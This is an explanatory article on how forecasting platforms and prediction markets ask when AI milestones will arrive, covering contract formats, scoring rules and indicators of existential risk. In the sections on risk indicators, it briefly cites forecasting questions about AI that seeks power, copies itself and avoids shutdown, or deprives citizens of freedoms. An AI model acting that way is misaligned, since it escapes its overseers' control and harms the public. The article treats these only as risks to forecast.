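# Prediction-market questions about AI milestones: asking for a year of arrival or asking whether it happens by a date

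## What are the two ways of asking when an AI milestone will arrive?

An AI milestone is the first time artificial intelligence does some stated thing, such as reaching a certain score on a test, earning a company a certain sum, or matching people at most kinds of work. Writers of forecasting questions can ask in which year the milestone will arrive, or they can name a date and ask whether it will arrive before then. Metaculus, a website where members of the public enter forecasts and are scored on them, lists both among its usual question forms: will X happen by date Y, and when will X occur.

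A forum thread that invited readers to say which testable questions they would most like a market on mixed the two formats. Its three examples were the year in which world hunger drops below 5%, the year in which an AI writes an Oscar-winning screenplay, and whether next year will rank among the ten hottest on record. The choice of format matters little in conversation, but it starts to matter once money or a score depends on the answer. A forecaster needs much more information to say when an AI will write that screenplay than to say whether one will have done so by 2030, and nobody can work out the year from a single by-date answer.

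### Contracts, prices and resolution

A prediction market is a market in contracts whose payout depends on a future event. Kalshi, an American exchange, describes the ordinary kind in *What is an Event Contract?* Each contract is based on a yes-or-no question and pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Traders order Yes or No at any price from 1 to 99 cents. If one trader offers 70 cents for Yes and another offers 30 cents for No, the exchange pairs them because their offers add up to a dollar, which later goes to whoever was right. Kalshi's *How are prices determined* uses the same prices in a made-up example about whether a company will launch a product by the end of the year. A buyer at 70 cents breaks even, fees aside, if such events happen seven times in ten, so people read the price as a 70% probability.

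Treating a contract's price as a probability is a fair first approximation. In *Makers and Takers*, Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026) examined 46,282 Kalshi contracts from the exchange's opening in 2021 to April 2025. They found that events with higher prices happened more often, and that prices became more accurate as the close approached. The approximation fails for the cheapest contracts. People who bought contracts for less than 10 cents lost over 60% of their money, so an AI event whose contract costs 5 cents probably has a chance well below 5%. However, all the prices in the dataset come from the last ten days before a market closed, so they are a weak guide to contracts with years left to run. The prices of Yes and No also usually add up to more than $1, so they give a range instead of a single probability. Six days before the release of a US inflation figure in May 2025, Yes on one contract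 cost 32 cents and No cost 72, which puts the market's probability somewhere between 28% and 32%.

A price also need not equal the traders' average belief. The economist Charles Manski showed in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets* that if traders disagree and don't mind risk, the price only determines a range for their mean belief, centered on the price. In Bürgi and colleagues' restatement, if traders stake all their wealth on the side they prefer, a price p is compatible with a mean belief anywhere from p² to 2p − p². At 70 cents, that range is 49% to 91%. This is close to a worst case. Bürgi and colleagues also cite models with more cautious traders in which the price equals the average belief, provided that opinions are spread symmetrically around it.

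A prediction-market question is resolved when somebody decides what happened and the contracts pay. That person or body applies the resolution criteria, which are the written conditions that determine the outcome, and usually consults a resolution source, which may be a publication, dataset or organization. The cryptocurrency wallet Solflare reproduces one Kalshi contract in *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* The contract pays if OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announces by a given date that it has achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI, loosely a system as capable as people in all areas). The resolution source is OpenAI.

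Metaculus likens resolution criteria to a legal contract. Besides resolving a question as Yes or No, its administrators can resolve it as Ambiguous when nobody can establish what happened, or annul it when one of its assumptions turns out to be wrong. Nobody receives a score in either case.

### Scores instead of trades

Metaculus is a forecasting platform and says it is not a prediction market, because nobody there buys or sells anything. Members enter a probability between 0.1% and 99.9%, and the site combines these into a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. It scores every forecaster after the question resolves, so a member who agrees with everyone else can still earn a score, whereas a trader who thinks the market price is right has no reason to trade.

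Some scoring formulas reward forecasters for exaggerating. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of predicting whether a fair die will land on 6, where the honest answer is about 17%. If the score were the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, an honest forecaster would average 0.72 points per roll, while someone who claimed 5% would average 0.80. Metaculus instead uses the natural logarithm of that probability. Under this formula, the honest forecaster averages −0.45, which is higher than the −0.54 for a claim of 5% or the −0.51 for a claim of 30%.

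A scoring rule is proper if forecasters expect the best score when they report what they believe. *Proper Scoring Rules from Contracts to Markets* (Wang and Yu, 2026) gives a condition equivalent to S(p, p) ≥ S(q, p) for every q, where S(q, p) is the score that someone who believes p expects from reporting q.

### One point on a curve, or the whole curve

The arrival time T is the date on which the milestone first meets the question's criteria, or "never" if it doesn't meet them. For any date t, F(t) = P(T ≤ t) is the probability that the milestone has arrived by then. As t gets later, F can rise or stay level but cannot fall. It need not approach 1, since some milestones never arrive.

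A by-date contract is a yes/no contract that pays if the milestone arrives before a stated deadline, and its price is an estimate of F at that date. A market can consist of by-date contracts even if its title asks "when". Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?*, another copy of a Kalshi listing, consists entirely of contracts such as "Before Jan 1, 2030", and to price that one, a trader needs only an estimate of F(31 December 2029). The price would be the same whether traders expected AGI next spring or in the last week of 2029, and it doesn't show how the remaining probability is divided between later arrival and never. The contract can resolve Yes on any day before the deadline, but it can resolve No only after the deadline has passed.

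A deadline can strongly affect a contract's price, as a case in *Prediction Markets* (Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2004) shows. In the summer of 2003 the betting exchange Tradesports listed a contract that paid $100 if Admiral John Poindexter lost his post at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, by the end of August. Early trading put the chance at 40%. On 31 July reports that he would soon resign sent the price to around $80. The reports gave no date, and the price slid back toward $50 as August went on. On 12 August Poindexter wrote that he would resign on the 29th, and the price ended the day at $96. Traders may well have been sure by early August that he was leaving, but the contract would have paid them nothing if he had left in September.

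A year-of-arrival contract or question resolves to the year or date when the milestone arrives, and it has no deadline by which it must end. To answer it, a forecaster needs all of F, or at least some summary of it. It comes in three forms.

One way to ask for a year of arrival is to sell a contract that pays more the later the milestone arrives. Wolfers and Zitzewitz call any contract whose payout varies with a number an index contract, and its price reveals the mean of that number. The Iowa Electronic Market ran one on the 1988 presidential election that paid 2½ cents for each percentage point of a candidate's vote. An AI version might pay $1 for each year from 2026 until the milestone arrives, so arrival in 2031 would pay $5, and a price of $4 would put the mean at 2030. The price would summarize the entire curve in one number. A spread bet is similar, but it costs $1 and pays $2 if the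 milestone arrives after a certain date, and traders bid on the date. Because an even-money bet is fair only when winning and losing are equally likely, the bidding settles on the median.

A market can offer **one share for each year**, such as 2027, 2028 and 2029, ideally with a last option for "later or never". The share for the correct year pays $1. The prices should sum to about $1, and each year's price gives the amount by which F rises in that year. A user of Manifold, a play-money prediction site, once wrote that a proper date format should cover the whole distribution and not only the median, allow finer dates as the event approaches, keep the probability for an earlier date from exceeding that for a later one, and offer dates rather than plain numbers as options. The user thought Manifold's multiple-choice markets covered the whole distribution and offered real dates, while its numeric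 markets met the other two requirements imperfectly.

For "when" questions, including its long-running ones about general AI, Metaculus asks forecasters for a full probability distribution and scores it. Its forecasting guide gives the example "When will humans land on Mars?" Forecasters draw a curve over a range of dates, and can combine up to four independent bell curves to make it. The higher the curve is at the date the event occurs, the better they score. The formula is again a logarithm, this time of the curve's height.

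A question that asks for a date covers a limited range, and the event may happen after that range ends. Metaculus' *Numerical question updates* announced ranges with open edges, which let forecasters place probability beyond the last date, and Metaculus' *Question writing* tells authors to leave a bound open if there is even a small chance of an outcome past it. One question asked when SpaceX's Super Heavy booster would fly, with a range ending on 29 March 2022. The booster had not flown by then, so the question resolved as "later than 29 March 2022". In such a case Metaculus scores the forecast as if the question had been whether the event would happen by the last date, using only the total probability that the forecaster placed beyond it.

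A platform can also ask for only a summary and still give forecasters an incentive to report honestly, if it chooses a penalty that matches the summary. According to Wang and Yu, a forecaster's best report is the mean when the penalty is the squared error and the median when it is the absolute error.

### Turning a date ladder into yearly probabilities

A date ladder combines the two formats. It is a set of by-date contracts on the same milestone with successive deadlines. Each contract gives one point of F, and Wolfers and Zitzewitz observe that, in general, enough contracts in such a family reveal almost the whole distribution. The following example is an invented ladder, with prices as they might stand on 1 January 2027.

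| Contract | Price | Year | Chance of arrival in that year | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1 Jan 2028 | 20¢ | 2027 | 20% | 20 / 100 = 20% |
| Before 1 Jan 2029 | 40¢ | 2028 | 40 − 20 = 20% | 20 / 80 = 25% |
| Before 1 Jan 2030 | 52¢ | 2029 | 52 − 40 = 12% | 12 / 60 = 20% |
| Before 1 Jan 2031 | 58¢ | 2030 | 58 − 52 = 6% | 6 / 48 = 12.5% |
| (none) | | 2031 or later, or never | 100 − 58 = 42% | unknown |

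Subtracting each price from the next gives the chance of arrival in each year. The remaining 42% is the open tail, the probability that the milestone arrives after the last listed year or never. The ladder doesn't show how to divide this 42% between later years and never. Traders would leave 42% there whether they thought a milestone missed by 2030 was certain to arrive in 2031 or would never arrive.

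The hazard is the probability that the milestone arrives in a period, given that it has not arrived before. If F is a at the start of a year and b at the end, the hazard for that year is (b − a) / (1 − a). The table gives 2027 and 2028 the same 20%, but the hazard rises from 20% to 25% because only 80% of the probability remains at the start of 2028. The drop to 12.5% in 2030 would make sense if traders think that a milestone not reached after three years must be harder than it looked. As a check, multiplying the chances of getting through each year without an arrival gives the tail probability, 0.80 × 0.75 × 0.80 × 0.875 = 0.42.

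Subtracting prices on a real ladder magnifies small errors. If each price could be off by 2 cents, the 6% for 2030 could be anything from 2% to 10%. Prices on separate contracts can also drift out of order, with a later deadline priced below an earlier one. Suppose the 2029 contract slipped to 35 cents while an earlier one stood at 40. A trader could buy Yes on the later date for 35 cents and No on the earlier date for 60. The pair costs 95 cents and pays at least a dollar whatever happens, or two dollars if the milestone arrives between the deadlines. Such trades push prices in a busy market back into order, but in a thin market the gap may persist because a profit of a few cents is hardly worth the trouble.

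A reader who wants a single year from the ladder can use the median, which is 2029 because F passes 50% during that year. The mean can't be computed, because part of the tail may be "never", which has no date to average. The weighted average of the four listed years is roughly 2028, but this is the expected arrival year only on the assumption that the milestone arrives before 2031.

A request in *Delegate a forecast*, a 2020 forum thread, separated the question of when a milestone would arrive from whether it would arrive at all. It asked for the year in which total revenue from OpenAI's API, the paid service through which other companies use its models, would reach $100 million, assuming it ever did, and suggested a separate yes/no estimate of whether it would. The forecaster who answered began with the yes/no question and gave a 94% chance that OpenAI would commercialise the API.

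## Which AI milestones tell us something about existential risk?

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a collapse from which humanity never recovers. Some researchers think advanced AI poses one, and they would most like to forecast the catastrophe itself. However, a question about the catastrophe would resolve Yes only when it was too late to use the answer, and a market on extinction could never pay the people who correctly bet on it.

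We also can't learn much from such a question while we wait for it to resolve. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, imagines a world where a large catastrophe has a 2% chance of happening. If that is the chance each year, the catastrophe takes 50 years to arrive on average, and until it does, forecasters who say 2% have a worse record than those who say roughly zero. The chance of getting through any ten years without a catastrophe is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%, so a decade of scores will usually favor the forecasters who said roughly zero, even though they were wrong about the risk. Forecasts can also affect the outcome. If a high probability frightens governments into acting and no catastrophe follows, the forecast may have been wrong, or the action it prompted may have prevented the catastrophe.

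Question writers therefore ask about milestones that serve as indicators, meaning measurable events that give evidence about something important that people cannot measure or bet on directly. An indicator can also come early enough to act on. *Aggressively reorienting the forecasting community towards AI resilience*, an undated post by a forecaster at the risk-monitoring group Sentinel, gives the example of a funder who promises to release $100 million once an AI-enabled cyberattack causes over $1 billion in damage. The funder could also release the money earlier, when a trusted forecast of such an attack reaches 5%. The promise costs little if the funder thinks the attack will never happen, so funders can use such promises to prepare for threats they doubt.

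### Two conditions for a good indicator

In *AI Governance* (2018), a research agenda from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Allan Dafoe asks for measures of AI performance that track or predict transformative capabilities, those that could radically change welfare, wealth or power. His two conditions for an indicator make this request more precise. Let E be the important event and Y the milestone.

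- P(Y | E) should be near 1. If the event happens, the milestone almost certainly happens too.
- P(not Y | not E) should be near 1. If the event doesn't happen, the milestone almost certainly doesn't either.

An Oscar for an AI-written screenplay would fail the first condition, because an AI could cause a catastrophe without ever writing a good film. A billion-dollar training run (the computation that produces an AI model) would fail the second, because companies would pay for one in many futures without a catastrophe. To serve as a warning, Y must also come well before E, which neither condition requires.

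Bayes' rule gives the probability of the event once the milestone has arrived:

P(E | Y) = P(Y | E) × P(E) / [P(Y | E) × P(E) + P(Y | not E) × P(not E)]

Suppose a forecaster gives the event a 10% chance, so that it happens in 100 of 1,000 possible futures. The table compares two invented indicators.

| | Strong indicator | Weak indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the milestone if the event happens | 90% | 90% |
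| Chance of the milestone if it doesn't | 5% | 75% |
| Futures with the milestone | 90 + 45 = 135 | 90 + 675 = 765 |
| Chance of the event if the milestone arrives | 90 / 135 = 67% | 90 / 765 = 12% |
| Chance of the event if it doesn't arrive | 10 / 865 = 1% | 10 / 235 = 4% |

Both indicators meet the first condition equally well, so they differ only on the second. The arrival of the weak milestone raises the forecaster's estimate from 10% to 12%, which hardly justifies writing a question. The second condition also gets harder to meet as the event gets rarer. If the forecaster had started at 1%, even the strong indicator would have raised the estimate to only 15%, because false alarms from the many safe futures would far outnumber true alarms.

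### Scoring a question by how much it would change minds

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has tried to identify the real questions that come closest to being strong indicators. It scores each one by its value of information, which is how much a forecaster expects the answer to change their belief about an "ultimate question" such as whether AI will cause human extinction. The score depends on how likely each answer is, so an event that would sharply raise a forecaster's estimate of the risk but almost certainly won't happen scores low. The measure counts the size of the change and ignores its direction. Otherwise upward and downward changes would cancel out, because the average of a consistent forecaster's possible future beliefs, weighted by their probabilities, equals their present belief.

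FRI reports a question's value as a percentage of the maximum, which is what the forecaster would gain from learning the answer to the ultimate question. FRI's published examples fit a logarithmic scale. On that scale, a question's value is the improvement the forecaster expects it to make to their logarithmic score (the kind Metaculus uses) on the ultimate question, divided by the improvement they would expect from learning the answer. The strong indicator in the table scores 57% on this scale and the weak one 2%.

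In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) used the measure to test a way of generating questions. They interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, people with an excellent record on general forecasting questions. Each interviewee gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, which the study defined as a fall in the world's population below 5,000 with AI as a proximate cause. The interviewees then named events that they thought were at least 10% likely and would shift this probability a good deal, in some cases assuming that an earlier event had happened.

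The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions with resolution criteria. Eight superforecasters estimated the chance of a Yes on each, and how likely they would consider extinction after a Yes and after a No. The method suits yes/no questions because forecasters have to consider only two outcomes. With a year-of-arrival question, they would need a separate estimate of extinction risk for every year.

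McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of their own questions with the ten AI questions that had the most forecasters on two popular platforms. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten platform questions. These were the top five in each group, with their average scores.

| From the interviews | Score | From the platforms | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual | 6.34% | Success at "superalignment" | 0.28% |
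| AI systems deprive many citizens of basic freedoms | 3.55% | A computer passes the Turing test set in a bet between Kurzweil and Kapor | 0.27% |
| Revenue from deep learning | 1.68% | Brain emulation | 0.23% |
| Developers have to disable a power-seeking AI | 1.59% | Human-machine intelligence parity | 0.14% |
| Extinction-level pathogens become feasible | 1.37% | Restrictions on computing power | 0.13% |

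Interview questions that resolve by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as platform questions that resolve by then (p = 0.025). The ratio was eleven for questions that resolve between 2050 and 2070, but it was not statistically significant because there were so few questions and forecasters.

The top question scored well partly because the event it describes is already close to the catastrophe. Many people would have died by the time it resolved Yes, so it makes a poor warning. The second-ranked question is more useful. It resolves Yes if, by 2030, AI systems in some country do any of several specified things, such as keeping at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election, or freezing assets for over a year in a way that affects at least 1% of the population. The fourth resolves Yes only if developers try to disable or destroy an AI, at a cost of more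 than $5 million, after it has hacked systems, taken control of money or otherwise sought power.

Many people forecast on questions about machines matching human intelligence, but the one such question in the table scored about a forty-fifth as much as the top question. Popularity is a poor guide to how informative a question is about existential risk, because people forecast on questions that interest them for their own sake. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge this, and the comparison is a little unfair to the platforms, which never set out to write indicators of extinction.

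The scores also depend on who gives them. The superforecasters, who were relatively skeptical about AI risk, preferred questions about concrete harm. The experts, whose average estimate of the risk was 17%, cared more about advanced capabilities and alignment, the problem of making an AI pursue the goals its developers intend. One question they rated highly is whether the world will still lack an aligned AGI in 2070. All the forecasters were also predicting how they would change their minds, often after very little thought, and people may be bad at that. FRI has suggested checking whether they update as they said they would, starting in 2030, when the first questions resolve.

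### Why the best questions barely narrowed the disagreement

A question can be informative to one person without helping to settle a disagreement. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people in April and May 2023. Eleven were skeptics, made up of nine superforecasters and two experts. The other eleven were experts concerned about AI, recruited through the effective altruism community and through staff at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation that funded the study. Over eight weeks they read, argued online and held video calls, and the median skeptic put in 80 hours. They were looking for "cruxes" that could help settle the disagreement, mostly questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would change each group's estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100.

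The median skeptic's estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates credited the attention that policymakers and the public had begun to pay to AI risk after the release of GPT-4, so the skeptics didn't necessarily cause the drop. Each group understood the other's arguments and could summarize them well.

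A shared indicator may not bring such people together. Suppose both groups accepted the earlier table's figures for the strong indicator. By Bayes' rule, its arrival would raise the concerned group's estimate from 20% to 82% and the skeptics' from 0.12% to about 2%, widening the gap between them from 20 percentage points to 80. If the milestone failed to arrive, the estimates would fall to 2.6% and 0.01%, and the groups would nearly agree. FRI therefore uses another measure, the value of discrimination, which is how much the answer to a question is expected to change the difference between two people's beliefs.

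One of the best questions for narrowing the gap was whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems for catastrophic risks, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI had developed dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself without help and avoiding shutdown. The skeptics distrusted theoretical arguments but said that a real demonstration would shift their views, while the concerned group would be reassured if years passed without one. For the median pair of opponents, though, learning the answer was expected to shrink the gap only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, about 5%.

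The questions did better at informing individuals. For at least half of each group, some question was at least 5 to 10% as informative as the oracle. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with a skeptic who gives the catastrophe a 1% chance and a crux a 20% chance. The skeptic's 1% would rise to 3.37% if the crux happened and fall to 0.41% if it didn't. In Dafoe's terms, Bayes' rule then gives a P(Y | E) of 67% and a P(not Y | not E) of 80%. So a question that is good by this study's standards is still far from meeting either condition.

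The two groups mostly wanted different evidence. The concerned participants ranked questions about alignment highest, while the skeptics preferred questions about lethal technologies and harmful power-seeking by AI. One highly informative question for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds. Questions about near-term economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities, which make up a large share of the AI questions on prediction sites, were weak cruxes. This is in slight tension with the other study, where deep-learning revenue ranked third, although its score was only 1.68%.

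Capability milestones may have done so badly partly because the groups already agreed about them. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, so a Yes on that question would surprise hardly anyone. They disagreed far more about timing. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450. The groups gave similar chances (40% and 30%) to a broader set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, which included large falls in population or well-being. A question with a deadline of 2100 makes their views look further apart than they are over the long run.

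### Important questions that nobody can resolve

The interviews in *Conditional Trees* started with what experts cared about and then turned to finding wording that a judge could apply. The search for such wording often fails. Sempere's *AI safety forecasting questions*, a long list commissioned by Open Philanthropy, rates questions from one to three stars for importance. It marks 75 of the 146 three-star questions as suitable for forecasting tournaments and 52 as possibly unresolvable or too difficult to resolve. Those 52 include how long it will take to go from automating 15% of labor to 60%, and when people will discover that an AI has sent copies of itself over the internet without being told to.

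The list describes the boundary as "fairly arbitrary". Manifold has looser rules than Metaculus and was expected to accept questions that Metaculus would reject. Many of the questions are worded so that a "resolution council" of trusted judges can settle them with a best estimate.

The list also includes pairs of questions in which the second is easier to resolve but measures company behavior less directly. One question asks how many AI companies will have let an outside group, the Alignment Research Center, examine a model before its commercial release, and the list marks it as hard to resolve. The second version, which is fit for a tournament, asks how many will *publicly be known* to have done so. Another pair replaces a de facto agreement among American companies to avoid training runs above a certain size with a public agreement. A judge could settle either new question from news reports,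 but companies could change the answer by being more or less secretive, without otherwise changing their behavior.

Sempere's essay on the hurdles of forecasting contains a broader version of this objection. The first questions in Metaculus' AI progress tournament asked about the number of papers on language processing, the share of software and information services in American GDP, and the price-performance of graphics chips. These are easy to measure, but Sempere doubts that anyone is about to make a decision that depends on them. Questions about whether a particular line of safety research will succeed would be more relevant to real decisions, though Sempere concedes that they might be worse forecasting questions.

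*Conditional Trees* partly answers the objection. Its scores show that a question can have definite resolution criteria and still be several times as informative as the popular ones. Sempere takes another reply from *Future Indices*, a report by the think tank CSET. A writer can ask several overlapping questions about the same vague concept, such as questions that define AGI differently, and combine the answers into an index instead of looking for one perfect question.

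Several mediocre milestones can together raise a forecast substantially if each supplies separate evidence. If a milestone is three times as likely when the event is coming as when it isn't, its arrival raises a 10% forecast to 25%. A second such milestone would raise it to 50%, and a third to 75%. Three versions of nearly the same question would leave the forecast close to 25%, since whatever caused one false alarm would probably cause all three. The questions therefore need to concern the same event without being so similar that they produce false alarms together.

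An index also takes more work to write, and Sempere notes that forecasters can find a bundle of similar questions dull. Some concepts, such as "disempowering humanity", remain ambiguous no matter how many questions an index includes about them. An index also can't cover a danger its designers didn't think of. The *Aggressively reorienting* post warns against relying on a named list of threats, partly because defenses against an expected attack may lead an attacker to choose another. If everyone watches for AI-assisted biological weapons and prepares well for them, the indicators for those weapons may stay low while a different danger grows.

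## What does a year-of-arrival contract reward?

The three ways of asking for a milestone's year of arrival reward different skills. A contract whose payout grows with the year rewards traders who estimate the mean well. Shares in single years reward traders who notice that the market has mispriced one year, and a score for a full probability distribution rewards forecasters who estimate the whole curve accurately.

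### A payout that grows with the year

With the contract that pays $1 for each year from 2026 until the milestone arrives, a trader can expect to profit by buying if their mean arrival year is later than the one the price implies, and by selling if it is earlier. Other knowledge about the timing earns them nothing. A trader who is certain of 2034 and one who gives even chances to 2029 and 2039 would both value the contract at $8.

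A single mean is hard to use when opinion is divided. *The Gates Hillman prediction market* (Othman and Sandholm, 2013) describes a hypothetical market on American inflation over five years, in which some traders expect a very low figure and others a very high one. The price would settle in the middle. It might estimate the mean accurately, but a government that planned for that level of inflation would be preparing for an outcome almost nobody expected.

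The mean also depends on how the contract treats the open tail. Suppose a forecaster gives 20% each to 2027, 2028, 2029, 2035 and "2049 or later". The median is 2029, but computing the mean requires a date for the last group. If it counts as 2049, the mean is (2027 + 2028 + 2029 + 2035 + 2049) / 5 = 2033.6. If it counts as 2100, the mean becomes 2043.8, while the median stays at 2029. In general, assigning a tail of probability w a date D years later adds w × D years to the mean, which here is 0.2 × 51 = 10.2 years.

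A real contract would need a cap, since nobody can keep paying $1 a year for a milestone that never arrives. With a cap at 2049, the contract pays exactly as much as one No share for each 1 January deadline from 2027 to 2049 on a date ladder. At this forecaster's probabilities, those 23 shares are worth $7.60, which again gives the mean of 2033.6. The deadlines from 2036 onward account for $2.80 of that. Raising the cap to 2100 would add another 51 No shares at 20 cents each, and almost three quarters of the contract's value would then come from deadlines after 2035. Traders would mostly be betting on the size of the tail, even if readers of the price cared about the next five years.

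The spread bet, which settles on the median, avoids this problem as long as the tail holds less than half of the probability. But the median can jump when the forecast has a gap. If the forecaster moved 11 percentage points of probability from 2029 to 2035, the median would jump six years, although the mean would rise by only eight months.

### One share for each year

A trader in a market with one share per year needs a view only on the years they trade. If the 2029 share costs 12 cents and a trader gives that year a 20% chance, they expect to earn 8 cents per share, whatever they think about 2040. Someone who knows only that no company will attempt the milestone before 2028 can sell the 2027 share without trading the later years. The market can therefore combine knowledge from people who each understand a small part of the problem.

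The shares pay nothing for a near miss. A trader who buys 2029 shares loses the whole stake if the milestone arrives on 2 January 2030, just as if it had arrived in 2045. Also buying shares for the neighboring years protects against this, but the extra cost reduces the profit.

This problem is worse in a contest that lets each person name only one year. Wang and Yu point out that a reward for exact matches leads forecasters to report the mode, the most likely outcome. Someone who gives 15% to 2028, nothing to earlier years and at most 10% to any later year would name 2028, even though they see an 85% chance that the milestone will arrive later or never.

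### A score for the whole curve

A platform that collects full distributions can score them in several ways, including the logarithmic score, ln p. Here p is the probability the forecaster gave to the actual year of arrival or, if the forecast is a smooth curve, the curve's height at the date of arrival.

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) uses F, the forecaster's probability that the milestone has arrived by each date. The correct value of F turns out to be 0 before the arrival time T and 1 from then on. The CRPS squares the gap between the forecast and the correct value at every date and adds up the results:

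CRPS = ∫ (F(t) − 1[t ≥ T])² dt

Here 1[t ≥ T] is 1 if the milestone has arrived by t and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who puts all their probability on one date scores the number of years they missed by. The table below compares three invented forecasts, in whole years, for a milestone that arrives in 2029.

| Forecast | Logarithmic score (higher is better) | CRPS in years (lower is better) |
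|---|---|---|
| A: 40% on 2028, 20% on 2029, 40% on 2030 | ln 0.2 = −1.61 | 2 × 0.4² = 0.32 |
| B: 40% on 2027, 20% on 2029, 40% on 2031 | ln 0.2 = −1.61 | 4 × 0.4² = 0.64 |
| C: 30% on 2029, 70% on 2049 | ln 0.3 = −1.20 | 20 × 0.7² = 9.80 |

A and B get the same logarithmic score because both gave 2029 the same probability. A has a better CRPS than B because its other guesses were closer. C has the best logarithmic score but by far the worst CRPS. The CRPS also brings back the problem of choosing a year for the tail. If C's 70% counted as 2100 instead of 2049, its CRPS would rise from 9.8 to 34.8 years and its logarithmic score would stay the same.

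Both scores are proper. The CRPS is proper because the squared gap at any date t is a penalty on the forecaster's answer to "Will the milestone arrive by t?", and reporting an honest probability minimizes the expected penalty. The CRPS adds up these penalties over every possible deadline, so it works like a date ladder with infinitely many rungs.

Metaculus chose logarithmic scores partly because it wants to forecast unlikely but consequential events. Suppose one forecaster gives such an event a 1% chance, another gives it 0.1%, and it happens. Their squared errors are almost the same, at 0.980 and 0.998, but their logarithmic scores differ by 2.3, as much as if they had given it 100% and 10%.

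A forecaster who gave the correct date zero probability would have a logarithmic score of minus infinity. To prevent this, Metaculus adds a flat curve with a height of 0.01 to every distribution. It then rescales the results into a "baseline" score, on which a flat forecast over the question's range gets 0, the worst possible forecast gets −230 and the best gets +183. Only the total probability past the end of the range counts, so a forecaster on a question ending in 2050 scores the same whether they expected 2051 or 2300.

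A platform might prefer to ask only for a best guess and a measure of uncertainty, such as the variance. Wang and Yu show that no scoring formula can make people report the variance honestly if they report nothing else. For an event that either happens or doesn't, someone who is sure it will happen and someone who is sure it won't both have a variance of zero. A formula that rewards both for honesty must give a report of zero the best available score whether or not the event happens, so everyone else also does best by reporting zero. Scoring formulas can reward honest reports of quantiles, so a platform could instead ask for the dates by which the forecaster thinks the milestone has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having arrived.

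### What moved Manifold's "AGI When?"

Manifold's *AGI When?* has one share per year and resolves to the year when an AI exists that can pass a demanding Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a human in conversation. Traders bet in mana (Ṁ), Manifold's play money. According to its description, the market is meant to find the Manifold community's median prediction, but the "expected" year that Manifold displays in large figures is a mean.

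One trader noticed, apparently in the spring of 2025, that the headline showed 2031 even though the probabilities for 2025 to 2029 added up to 62%, which puts the median in 2029 or earlier. Another trader explained that the headline was a weighted sum of the years. The figures are compatible because, if the 62% was centered on 2027, the other 38% only had to average about 2037 or 2038 to pull the mean up to 2031.

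Traders also asked whether the 2049 share covered later years. One who had bet heavily on "after 2025" worried about losing everything if the milestone arrived in 2051. Others replied that the market would resolve to 2049 if the milestone hadn't arrived by the end of 2048, so the last share meant "2049 or later". The headline is therefore the mean of a distribution that Manifold has cut off at 2049.

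Saved copies of the page seem to show this mean rising from 2032 in December 2025 to between 2036 and 2038 in March 2026 and 2046 in May 2026. But a copy's save date isn't always the date of the price it shows.

| Copy | Expected year | Total traded | Probable date of the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold, saved 14 December 2025 | 2032 | Ṁ650k | Before April 2025 |
| Manifold, saved 8 April 2025 | 2031 | Ṁ970k | By 8 April 2025 |
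| Manifold, saved 18 May 2025 | 2034 | Ṁ980k | April or May 2025 |
| Manifold, saved 9 May 2026 | 2046 | Ṁ1.1m | Between May 2025 and February 2026 |
| Manifold, saved 7 March 2026 | 2038 | Ṁ1.1m | February or March 2026 |
| Manifold, saved 7 March 2026 | 2036 | Ṁ1.1m | By 7 March 2026 |

The total traded can only grow, so the December copy, with Ṁ650k, must show an older price than the April copy, with Ṁ970k. The comments in the December copy also suggest an earlier date, since traders were still wondering how good GPT-5 would be. The copy with 2046 lacks comments from February 2026 that appear in the copy with 2038, so the 2046 price is probably older. If so, the mean rose to 2046 at some point and had fallen about eight years by March 2026, rather than climbing steadily through the spring.

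The traders did not explain the 2046 price in their comments, but a mean that late requires a very unusual distribution. If the last share counts as 2049, at most a quarter of the probability can lie in 2035 or earlier, whereas in spring 2025 traders had put 62% on the years up to 2029. They may have become much more pessimistic about AI progress and then partly changed their minds. Several other things could also have moved the mean, even if traders' views on AI progress had not changed this way.

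The mean rose by three years between the copies of 8 April and 18 May 2025, and a few trades might have been enough to cause this, since the total traded grew by only about Ṁ10,000, or 1%. Moving 15 percentage points of probability from 2029 to 2049 would raise the mean that much. In the oldest copy, a trader complained that one person could swing the expected year if nobody was ready to push it back. The trader blamed the market's design, which at the time had extra fees and no limit orders (standing offers to trade at a stated price). The share for 2043 cost three times as much as those for 2042 and 2044, and it jumped to 13% while the trader was writing the comment.

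Traders can also become more pessimistic about the test than about AI. In February 2026, one sold their shares and called the market fundamentally flawed, because someone would have to organize the test and someone would have to build an advanced model that would pose as human. Another trader in the same discussion put the chance of arrival between August and December 2026 at 90%. When people sell because they doubt that a test will take place, they push the mean later, even if they think AI is advancing quickly.

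The mean also rises as years pass without an arrival, even if the forecaster's hazards for later years stay the same. In the earlier example with five groups, if 2027 ended without an arrival and the forecaster spread that year's 20% evenly over the other four groups, the mean would rise from 2033.6 to about 2035.3. This effect is too small to explain a mean of 2046, but it raises the expected year a little each year.

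Thin trading is the explanation with the most direct evidence, because the estimate has already moved by three years once on 1% more trading. The 2046 figure is weak evidence that traders' views about AI changed, and nobody should quote it as a forecast for May 2026.

### A market with 365 possible days

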